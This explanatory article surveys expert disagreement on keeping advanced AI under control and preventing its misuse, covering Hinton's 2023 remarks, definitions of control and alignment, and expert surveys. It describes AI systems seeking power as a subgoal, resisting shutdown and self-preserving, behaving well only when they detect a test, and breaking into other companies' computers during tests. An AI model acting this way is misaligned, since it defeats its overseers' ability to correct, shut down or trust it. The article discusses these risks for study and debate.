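# Expert disagreement on whether advanced AI can be controlled and whether its misuse can be prevented

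## Three separate questions about advanced AI

In the debate over AI's dangers, "advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems that companies build today and the stronger ones they hope to build. A general-purpose system can write text, program computers and solve mathematical problems, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Many now work as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and act on other systems with little human supervision. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and experts disagree about when, or whether, anyone will build it.

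Experts who worry about advanced AI are often uncertain about three different questions. The first is whether its effects will be good overall, once people have weighed new medicines and discoveries against lost jobs, fakery and possible catastrophes. The second is whether people can keep AI systems under control, including systems more capable than humans. The third is whether anyone can prevent misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, by criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. A person can be confident about one of these questions and doubtful about another, so calling someone an "optimist" or "pessimist" explains little about their views.

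### Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, announced in early May 2023 that he had left Google. In interviews over the following days, he raised all three questions and gave each a different answer.

Geoffrey Hinton was pessimistic about preventing misuse. He told the *New York Times* that it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors", as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, and gave elections and wars as examples of where AI could be misused. He suggested a treaty like the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention as a first step, though Hamilton (2023) noted in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that the convention had not stopped likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria.

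Geoffrey Hinton worried that people could lose control of AI even if nobody misused it. "It's not clear we're going to be able to control it," he said of AI that surpasses people, as Deseret News reported, because there are few cases of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He explained how this could happen in an interview by Bennett and Cuevas, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. Someone gives a system a reasonable goal and the ability to create subgoals, just as a traveller going to the airport first has to find a taxi. Because more power makes almost any goal easier to reach, a capable system may adopt getting power as a subgoal, whatever its users asked for.

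Hinton declined to take a side on the overall outcome. In the same interview he spoke of "huge positive potential" and "huge negative possibilities". His examples of benefits were AI doctors with the experience of hundreds of millions of patients, better materials for solar panels, and flood forecasts. Four days later, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he called it foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He also described a bad outcome that involves neither lost control nor malice, in which AI takes over jobs, productivity rises, and the gains go to the rich. He said this depends on how people organise society.

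Hinton also thought governments would be more likely to cooperate against some dangers than others. No government wants machines to take over, so he expected China, America and Europe to work together against that threat, as Cold War rivals did to avoid nuclear war. He was less hopeful about fake videos, because some politicians would gladly use them. His argument is weaker if a government trusts its own engineers to keep control, since it then has less reason to hold back. Even so, the argument helps explain why a remedy for one danger may fail against another.

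Hinton told an interviewer (Zhao, 2025) that the risks from misuse were more urgent than the risk of an AI takeover, and that he had chosen to warn about a takeover because people understood it less well.

### What experts mean by control

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. Experts use the word to mean at least three different things.

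The simplest form of control is being able to switch a system off. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, imagined in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). An off switch helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time and can still reach the switch. It also can't steer a system that people want to keep running.

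A more demanding sense of control is obedience. *Position* (2026) uses "controllability" to mean whether a system in use remains subject to explicit authority when its default behaviour is inadequate, contested or unsafe. For example, an operator has this kind of control if an agent stops when told to abandon a task halfway through.

Another question is whether a system's aims match what its developers, users or society intend. This match is usually called alignment, and a system without it is misaligned. A system's "aims" here are the results its behaviour tends towards, and the word implies nothing about feelings. Since developers, users and society often intend different things, a system can be aligned with one of them and misaligned with another.

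An obedient AI can still be disastrous if it isn't aligned. Norbert Wiener was among the first to explain why, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that if the rules for victory in a war game differ from what a country wishes, a machine that plays by those rules may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because the broom does exactly as he told it and he has no way to stop it.

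An AI system could also conceivably be aligned without being controlled. *Against Coercion* (2026) treats the two as separate issues, with control as only one way to achieve alignment. A system might instead arrive at human moral values by itself, or have rational grounds to accept a contract that benefits both it and people. The paper concedes that alignment is far harder to achieve without control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) ranks the possible failures from worst to least bad: a misaligned superintelligence that nobody controls, a misaligned one that people control, and an aligned one that nobody controls. The order of the last two is open to doubt, because people can still shut down a misaligned system they control, but nobody can correct an uncontrolled system if its alignment turns out to be slightly wrong.

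Control here means that people can direct, correct and shut down an AI system, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment is a separate property. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition is close to the wording of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. A chatbot that insults a customer has malfunctioned, but this is not loss of control, because its operator can quickly withdraw it. The report also describes a passive form, in which no system resists anyone but people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions.

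Chin and colleagues prefer to define control much more widely, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of their food supply because AI disrupts it, even if no AI gains control of anything. The definition is useful for thinking about outcomes, but it is probably too wide for the narrower dispute, since Chin and colleagues themselves say that such losses of control have existed for a long time.

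### The vocabulary of misuse

Misuse has to be deliberate, as when an extortionist has a chatbot write threats. A doctor who trusts a chatbot's wrong answer has made a mistake but hasn't misused it. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use of a model: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or restricting who gets access. Safeguards are hardest to maintain on an open-weight model because anyone can download its trained parameters, run the model, and modify it to remove the protections.

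Some harmful answers add no danger, because an attacker could find the same material in a library. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with other available means. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for both these tests and tests of control. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test makes its developers wrongly confident that they can control it and that it won't help attackers.

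When safeguards fail to stop a harm, the damage depends on societal resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover from it. Vaccine stockpiles and offline backups, for example, increase resilience. In the Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made resilience a separate field, arguing that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone is not enough.

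### How control and misuse combine

People may keep or lose control of AI, and they may or may not prevent serious misuse, which makes four possible situations. The scenarios in the table are invented, though three build on remarks Hinton made in May 2023.

| | Misuse prevented | Misuse not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| **Control kept** | AI agents at a drug company design a new antibiotic. Engineers notice that one agent is faulty and shut it down. The model refuses a stranger who asks for help with a pathogen. | An army sends robot soldiers into a neighbouring country. The robots follow every order and would stop at once if their commanders told them to. |
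| **Control lost** | A firm asks an AI system to run its data centres efficiently. The system acquires ever more servers and authority because they help with the task, until nobody can shut it down. No one meant any harm. | A ruler lets military robots create their own subgoals so that they fight better. They settle on gaining power, and the ruler cannot recall them. |

The robot army in the upper right is perfectly controlled, so better control alone does not resolve the worry about misuse. The upper left does not guarantee a good outcome either, because the antibiotic may be too expensive for most of the people who need it, and the company's chemists may be out of work.

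Simple classifications tend to miss the situation in the lower right. In the interview that Taylor reported, Hinton called something like it, with Vladimir Putin as the ruler, a "nightmare scenario". Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* likewise notes that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. The report still discusses malicious use and loss of control in separate chapters, which is reasonable because the evidence on each is different. Criminals already use AI, and investigators can study what they did, whereas a full loss of control has never happened.

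### What a single number hides

Experts often combine these questions into one figure, the "probability of doom". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The percentage alone does not show which risk he meant, but he presumably had loss of control in mind, because he accused the leading companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

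Take two imaginary experts. Expert A puts the chance of a catastrophe from lost control at 30% and the chance of one from misuse at 5%. Expert B reverses the figures. If the two risks are independent, the chance of escaping both is the product of the chances of escaping each, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.335, or 33.5%.

The sum is the same for both experts, so A and B would appear to agree completely in a survey that recorded only the total.

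Suppose that a research programme could halve the risk of losing control. The total risk would fall to 19.25% (1 − 0.85 × 0.95) by A's figures and to 31.75% (1 − 0.975 × 0.70) by B's. The programme would therefore remove about 14 percentage points of risk by A's estimate and less than 2 by B's. These reductions would be reversed for a programme that halved the risk from misuse. A would fund research on alignment and on reliable ways to shut systems down, while B would rather fund stronger safeguards, faster repair of software flaws and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

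Independence is a simplification, as the ruler with his robots shows, but it makes little difference to the totals. A and B would each have a total of 30% if the less likely catastrophe happened only when the more likely one did, and 35% if the two never happened together. These totals don't measure how good the outcome would be without a catastrophe. In the remaining two-thirds of cases, A may expect shared prosperity and B mass unemployment.

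### From Turing to September 2026

Control was the first of these worries to find well-known advocates. According to Veiga, Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that once a machine can design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow, which may lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought what mattered was giving the machines the aim of serving human beings, which today would be called alignment.

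Good returned to the subject in 1965, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes this proviso. Between Good's two texts, in May 1960, *Science* published an article by Wiener whose subtitle warned that learning machines may develop strategies at rates that "baffle their programmers". None of these passages mentions malicious users.

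By 2023 the worries had merged. That year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The statement did not specify how AI would cause extinction, so people who feared an engineered plague and people who feared machines escaping human control could both sign it. This helps explain its broad support, but it also means that the signatures are not evidence of agreement on either danger.

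The argument revived in September 2026, after several companies disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Two former Anthropic safety researchers publicly complained that existential threats were getting too little attention. Days later Amodei called for slower development and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. President Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development, though he accepted some regulation. Veiga, who surveyed the dispute for the Associated Press, divided the feared catastrophes into those in which AI escapes human control and those in which a rogue state or other malicious people use it, and found no consensus on how likely either is.

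### Who counts as an expert

Any claim that "experts disagree" depends on which experts were asked. More than 100 people contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* under Bengio and colleagues. Governments and international bodies nominated its advisory panel, and AI companies were among the reviewers. Its senior advisers include Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Center for AI Safety's statement was signed by researchers and by executives whose firms sell the technology.

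Hinton would give most weight to the people who build the systems. He told PBS that keeping control of a superintelligence will take many small experiments during development, and that philosophers' speculation cannot replace them, because anyone who has written a program knows how quickly testing it exposes false beliefs about it. But he also told Bennett and Cuevas that company employees tend to "self-censor". This complicates relying on the builders, who have the best access to frontier models but also have salaries, shares and colleagues to think of. Outsiders who can speak freely often have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

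Experts disagree partly about which harms deserve attention. Some object that talk of a machine takeover distracts from misinformation, fraud and discrimination, which hurt people now. When Bennett raised this objection, Hinton agreed that those harms were important and said he only wanted to add another to the list.

Each question also requires different knowledge. Police officers, security engineers and specialists in infectious disease know much about how attackers behave, and economists have studied earlier waves of automation. Nobody has experience controlling something more intelligent than people. A researcher who trains neural networks understands how they work better than almost anyone, but may know no more than a well-informed layperson about what stops a terrorist group from making a weapon.

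## What surveys of experts show

Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm, but most also see at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They mention people misusing AI as a worry more often than AI escaping control. These answers are compatible, but quoting only one gives a wrong impression of what experts think.

### Whether the effects will be good

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 in any of six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of the 2,778 people who took part. They were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good"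 to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

About two thirds of respondents (68%) gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. But 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median estimate for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Among those who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance, and among those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59% gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance.

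A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024. Their analysis of 4,260 responses, published in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found that 87% thought AI's benefits either outweighed its risks or balanced them. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the national statistics office. The 87% includes researchers who thought the benefits and risks were balanced, so the share who thought the benefits were greater is smaller. The question also concerned AI in general, so some respondents may have been judging the chatbots of 2024 rather than machines that outperform people at everything.

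Experts who see large benefits in AI can also see large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped respondents by how much of each they perceived. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both. Only 21% were simply positive, and just under 10% were sceptical.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Its organisers also put the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and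 42.0% of the public.

In two later rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would follow if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the round on dangers, held in May and June 2026, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the round on benefits, held in June and July 2026. In these forecasts, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years.

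| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 in 2023) | 85 | 95 |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel expects rapid progress to bring both larger benefits and greater risks. With a world population of about eight billion, the extra four percentage points of risk by 2050 amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. It would take 28 years of sparing 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases to offset that number. This rough calculation leaves out every other benefit, but it shows how two people could accept the same forecasts and still disagree about whether rapid progress would be good. The forecasts also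 cover any catastrophe related to AI, so it is unclear which danger the panel had in mind.

The panel doubted that health and wealth would make people happier. People around the world rated their lives at an average of 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are only 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. The experts also expected the economic gains to be uneven. If AI advanced rapidly, they expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent trend, while growth in developing economies would be close to the 6% of the 2000s.

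Foreign-policy specialists have similar doubts about who will benefit. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports on 362 responses, mostly from members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A little over half expected the economic gains to go to a few people in the most developed countries. Only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

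### Whether people can keep control

Grace and colleagues are among the few who have asked about control directly. They assigned respondents at random to one of three questions about extinction. One group of 1,321 estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and another 661 estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. Of those who read the general wording, 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who read the control wording. The published medians are all either 5% or 10%, so these shares imply medians of 5% and 10% respectively.

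Naming a loss of control therefore seems to have doubled the median. This is illogical, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Part of the explanation is that people prefer round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so a shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. In groups of this size, a shift that small may also be due to chance. It seems safer to conclude that many respondents saw loss of control as the main route to extinction, because they gave it about the same probability as extinction from AI in general.

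The same survey contains other hints about control. Most respondents (61%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that advanced AI may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half of respondents (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents also thought it harder than most other problems in AI, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. They considered taking actions to gain power, which was Hinton's main fear, the least likely of eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043.

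To find the beliefs behind such answers, Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts, two thirds of them academics, to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers tended to fall into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" expected it to remain software without goals of its own, thought the risks were overstated and wanted more capable systems sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and took catastrophic risks seriously.

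Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics and people in industry with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Safety researchers gave it an average score of 1.29, close to the lowest possible. Academics gave it 2.93 and people in industry 2.71, both slightly below the midpoint. Overall, 35% of respondents agreed with the statement.

The safety researchers' score comes from very few people. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, but probably only seven answered these questions, because every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them had also been through the Cambridge fellowship programme that paid for the survey. Their near-unanimity might be typical of safety researchers, but a group this small, drawn mostly from one programme, can't show that it is.

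Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the term for Hinton's argument about subgoals such as gaining power. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed in the off switch, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation may run the other way, because people who already fear a loss of control have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies, then rated the statements again, and their views barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a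 larger effect.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former US officials, conducted between April and July 2026. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so respondents did not agree on whether this was unlikely or probable. Of the respondents, 26% thought it difficult or impossible for operators to notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Nearly half said that how difficult this is "depends entirely on implementation".

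The 33% refers to AI "operating outside human control", and a full loss of control would be far worse than that. An agent that moved around a company's servers for a weekend before anyone noticed might meet that description. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI published its account of its agents' break-in at another company, so the respondents weren't reacting to that news.

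People who work on existential risk professionally were even more pessimistic about the long run. In February 2026, 59 leaders in that field gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, including war and pandemics. Several respondents added that disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survived it, so even this small group did not all mean the same thing by their estimates. Of the 59, 43 wanted their field to put more effort into the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, the respondents wanted slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Presumably they thought that human takeovers were getting too little attention, not necessarily that they were more likely.

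### What experts fear from misuse

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and deliberate misuse ranked near the top. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals ranked seventh. Grace and colleagues warn that these ratings don't distinguish between scenarios that people find likely and those they find unlikely but terrible.

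O'Donovan and colleagues in London asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at only 10.6% of answers. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%. A separate "misuse" category, with 9.9%, covered incorrect or inappropriate use rather than deliberate harm. The boundary between misuse and malicious use was blurred, because one answer that the team filed under misuse, about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", would have fitted under malicious use just as well.

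The figure for existential risk, which the team rounds to 3% and features in its summary, depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. They might have labelled a worry about losing control of AI as alignment and control, existential risk, "advanced AI" (2.0%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to 10.4%, almost the same as malicious use (10.6%), although the total may count some people twice because an answer could have up to three labels. But the coders also separated malicious use from related worries, including misinformation (8.8%), manipulation (1.9%) and fraud (0.9%). So the London researchers probably worried more about misuse than about losing control, but by less than a comparison of 10.6% with 3% suggests.

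Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 72% of national-security practitioners ranked misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI threats to the United States, while 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of AI operating outside human control was 33%. Respondents could therefore consider misuse a leading threat and still think control very insecure.

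Forecasts of damage from AI combine deliberate harm with accidents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, would have an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to arise from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. The superforecasters were more confident than the experts both that AI would benefit the United States and that it would cause a major harmful event.

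The threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion is also far below extinction. A train crash caused by a faulty AI controller could meet it without any attacker or any wider loss of control over AI. A high probability of meeting the threshold is therefore only weak evidence that large-scale misuse or loss of control is likely.

Cybercrime gives a better measure of misuse because its losses are already counted. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The panel's median expert expected losses in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow, more than double the 2025 figure, and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Many panellists expected deepfakes and personalised messages to increase fraud, and some argued that old computer systems and human habits put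 defenders at a disadvantage.

Governments can misuse AI too. The panel's median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Panellists who expected more of these democracies to become authoritarian cited surveillance, censorship and repression.

Whether safeguards can work may depend on how many organisations can build frontier models, a question that deeply divided the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents. Brandt and Segal found that 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors by 2035, while 46% expected it to remain with two or three. Few chose the middle of the scale. More than 80% expected the rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent. If both majorities are right, dozens of developers will work under conflicting rules,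 and a malicious user refused by one may get help from another.

### Who answers and who doesn't

Most of the people who received these questionnaires ignored them.

| Survey | Dates | Answers | Response | Source of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Authors in six AI venues |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | Authors of AI preprints |
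| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | About 10% | Mainly authors at one AI conference |
| Existential-risk leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Unknown | Guests at a summit |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–July 2026 | Varies by round | Unknown | Standing panel |
| Brandt and Segal | April–June 2026 | 362 | Unknown | Council members and partner institutes |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | 111 | 32% | Professional networks |

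The London team's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who opened and started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. The sample is very large, but the low response rate matters more than its size if the people who answered differ from those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

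Critics have said that the AI Impacts survey might have attracted people who already worried about extinction. To prevent this, Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitations only as "the future of AI progress" and paid participants $50. They then used public information to compare 369 people who had answered with 589 who had not. People from industry were 61% as common among those who answered, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. But seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

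These checks make it unlikely that an excess of worried specialists among the respondents explains the results. They can't rule out every bias, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't respond, and two people with the same job and number of citations may think very differently about AI. People who had thought a lot about the issue also gave a higher median probability of extinction, 9% compared with 5%. That may be because thinking about the dangers reveals how serious they are, or because frightened people think about them more.

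O'Donovan and colleagues also note that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides the variety and uncertainty of their opinions. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and that nobody should take the predictions as a reliable guide. They defend the survey by arguing that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that researchers know the technology better than most people. They also report how widely the answers vary, which weakens the complaint that the survey hides disagreement.

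Neither team is neutral. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on existential risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. The London team ends its paper by urging policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of "speculating on future potential risks". Each team asked questions that suited its view of what matters. This doesn't make the answers false, but it is a good reason to read the two surveys together.

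The smaller surveys are more selective. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. They warn that their sample may overrepresent people who regard AI as an important policy issue. Of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents who gave their location or age, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65. Answers differed by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting frontier AI to remain concentrated in a few hands, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

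Selection bias was most obvious among the existential-risk leaders. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their beliefs, circulated memos promoting work on AI-enabled human takeovers, and then presented the guests' answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that the guests had voted for many of the memos and had probably often answered the survey before reading them. Even if the organiser is right about the memos, people who devote their careers to preventing extinction will naturally think extinction more likely than other experts do.

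### How the wording changes the answer

The most quoted contrast between these surveys is that only 3% of the London researchers were most worried about existential risk, while between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. These results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of a flood of fake news at 99% might well answer "fake news" when allowed only one worry. The London question can show what worries researchers most, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

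Small changes in wording have also produced very large differences among people answering the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The questions are nearly identical, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected machines to master all tasks in about 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year expected it to take about 34.

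Framing affects the public's answers even more. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various catastrophes. As part of the same research, they found that college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People gave far lower numbers after seeing examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are probably less easily swayed because they are used to numbers. That sounds right, but the 69-year gap between researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations shows that framing still affects them considerably.

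Some questions also require respondents to assume that advanced AI will exist. The AI Impacts respondents had to suppose that machines would one day outperform people at every task, then judge whether the result would be good. Someone who thinks such machines will probably never exist, but would be extremely dangerous if they did, would give a high probability of a bad outcome on that question and a low probability of extinction by 2100.

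### How well experts forecast

Karger's forecasting tournament is the best-known attempt to compare AI experts with superforecasters, people who have a record of accurate predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert and 4.75% for the median specialist in existential risk. The superforecasters' record may be a reason to trust them more, since the experts don't have one.

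By mid-2025, several of the tournament's short-term questions about AI progress could be scored. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the experts' 3%. It doesn't prove the experts right, because predicting test scores and predicting extinction draw on different knowledge, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet.

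Experts, too, have repeatedly had to bring their forecasts forward. Between summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the year by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines mastering every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers surveyed in 2023 or 2024 had not seen the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so their answers on control and misuse concern systems they could only imagine. It isn't clear how seeing these agents would have changed their answers. Watching an agent break into another company's computers might make someone less confident that AI can be controlled, while using the same technology to find and repair software flaws might make someone more hopeful about preventing misuse.

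Even forecasts made in 2026 have quickly become outdated. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that the experts expected by December had already happened.

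## The case that superhuman AI cannot be controlled by known methods

The most pessimistic experts think that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that building one soon would probably end in human extinction. They argue that developers can train a system to behave well but cannot choose its goals, and that most goals give a capable system reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. They also argue that a system more capable than its overseers can foresee their actions, and that if people lose control of such a system once, they may not get a second attempt.

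People who accept most of this case draw different conclusions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares runs, holds that present techniques would fail and that development should stop. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that control is impossible in principle. Hinton thinks people can't keep control by outthinking AI, but might survive if it cares about them.

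The fullest statement of the argument is MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay published in December 2024 and updated a year later. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### From training to unintended goals

Engineers build a modern AI model by arranging billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive structure. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights while it processes trillions of words, so nobody writes the rules that the model follows. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) explains that engineers can look at all these numbers and still not know what behaviour they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI as "grown, not crafted".

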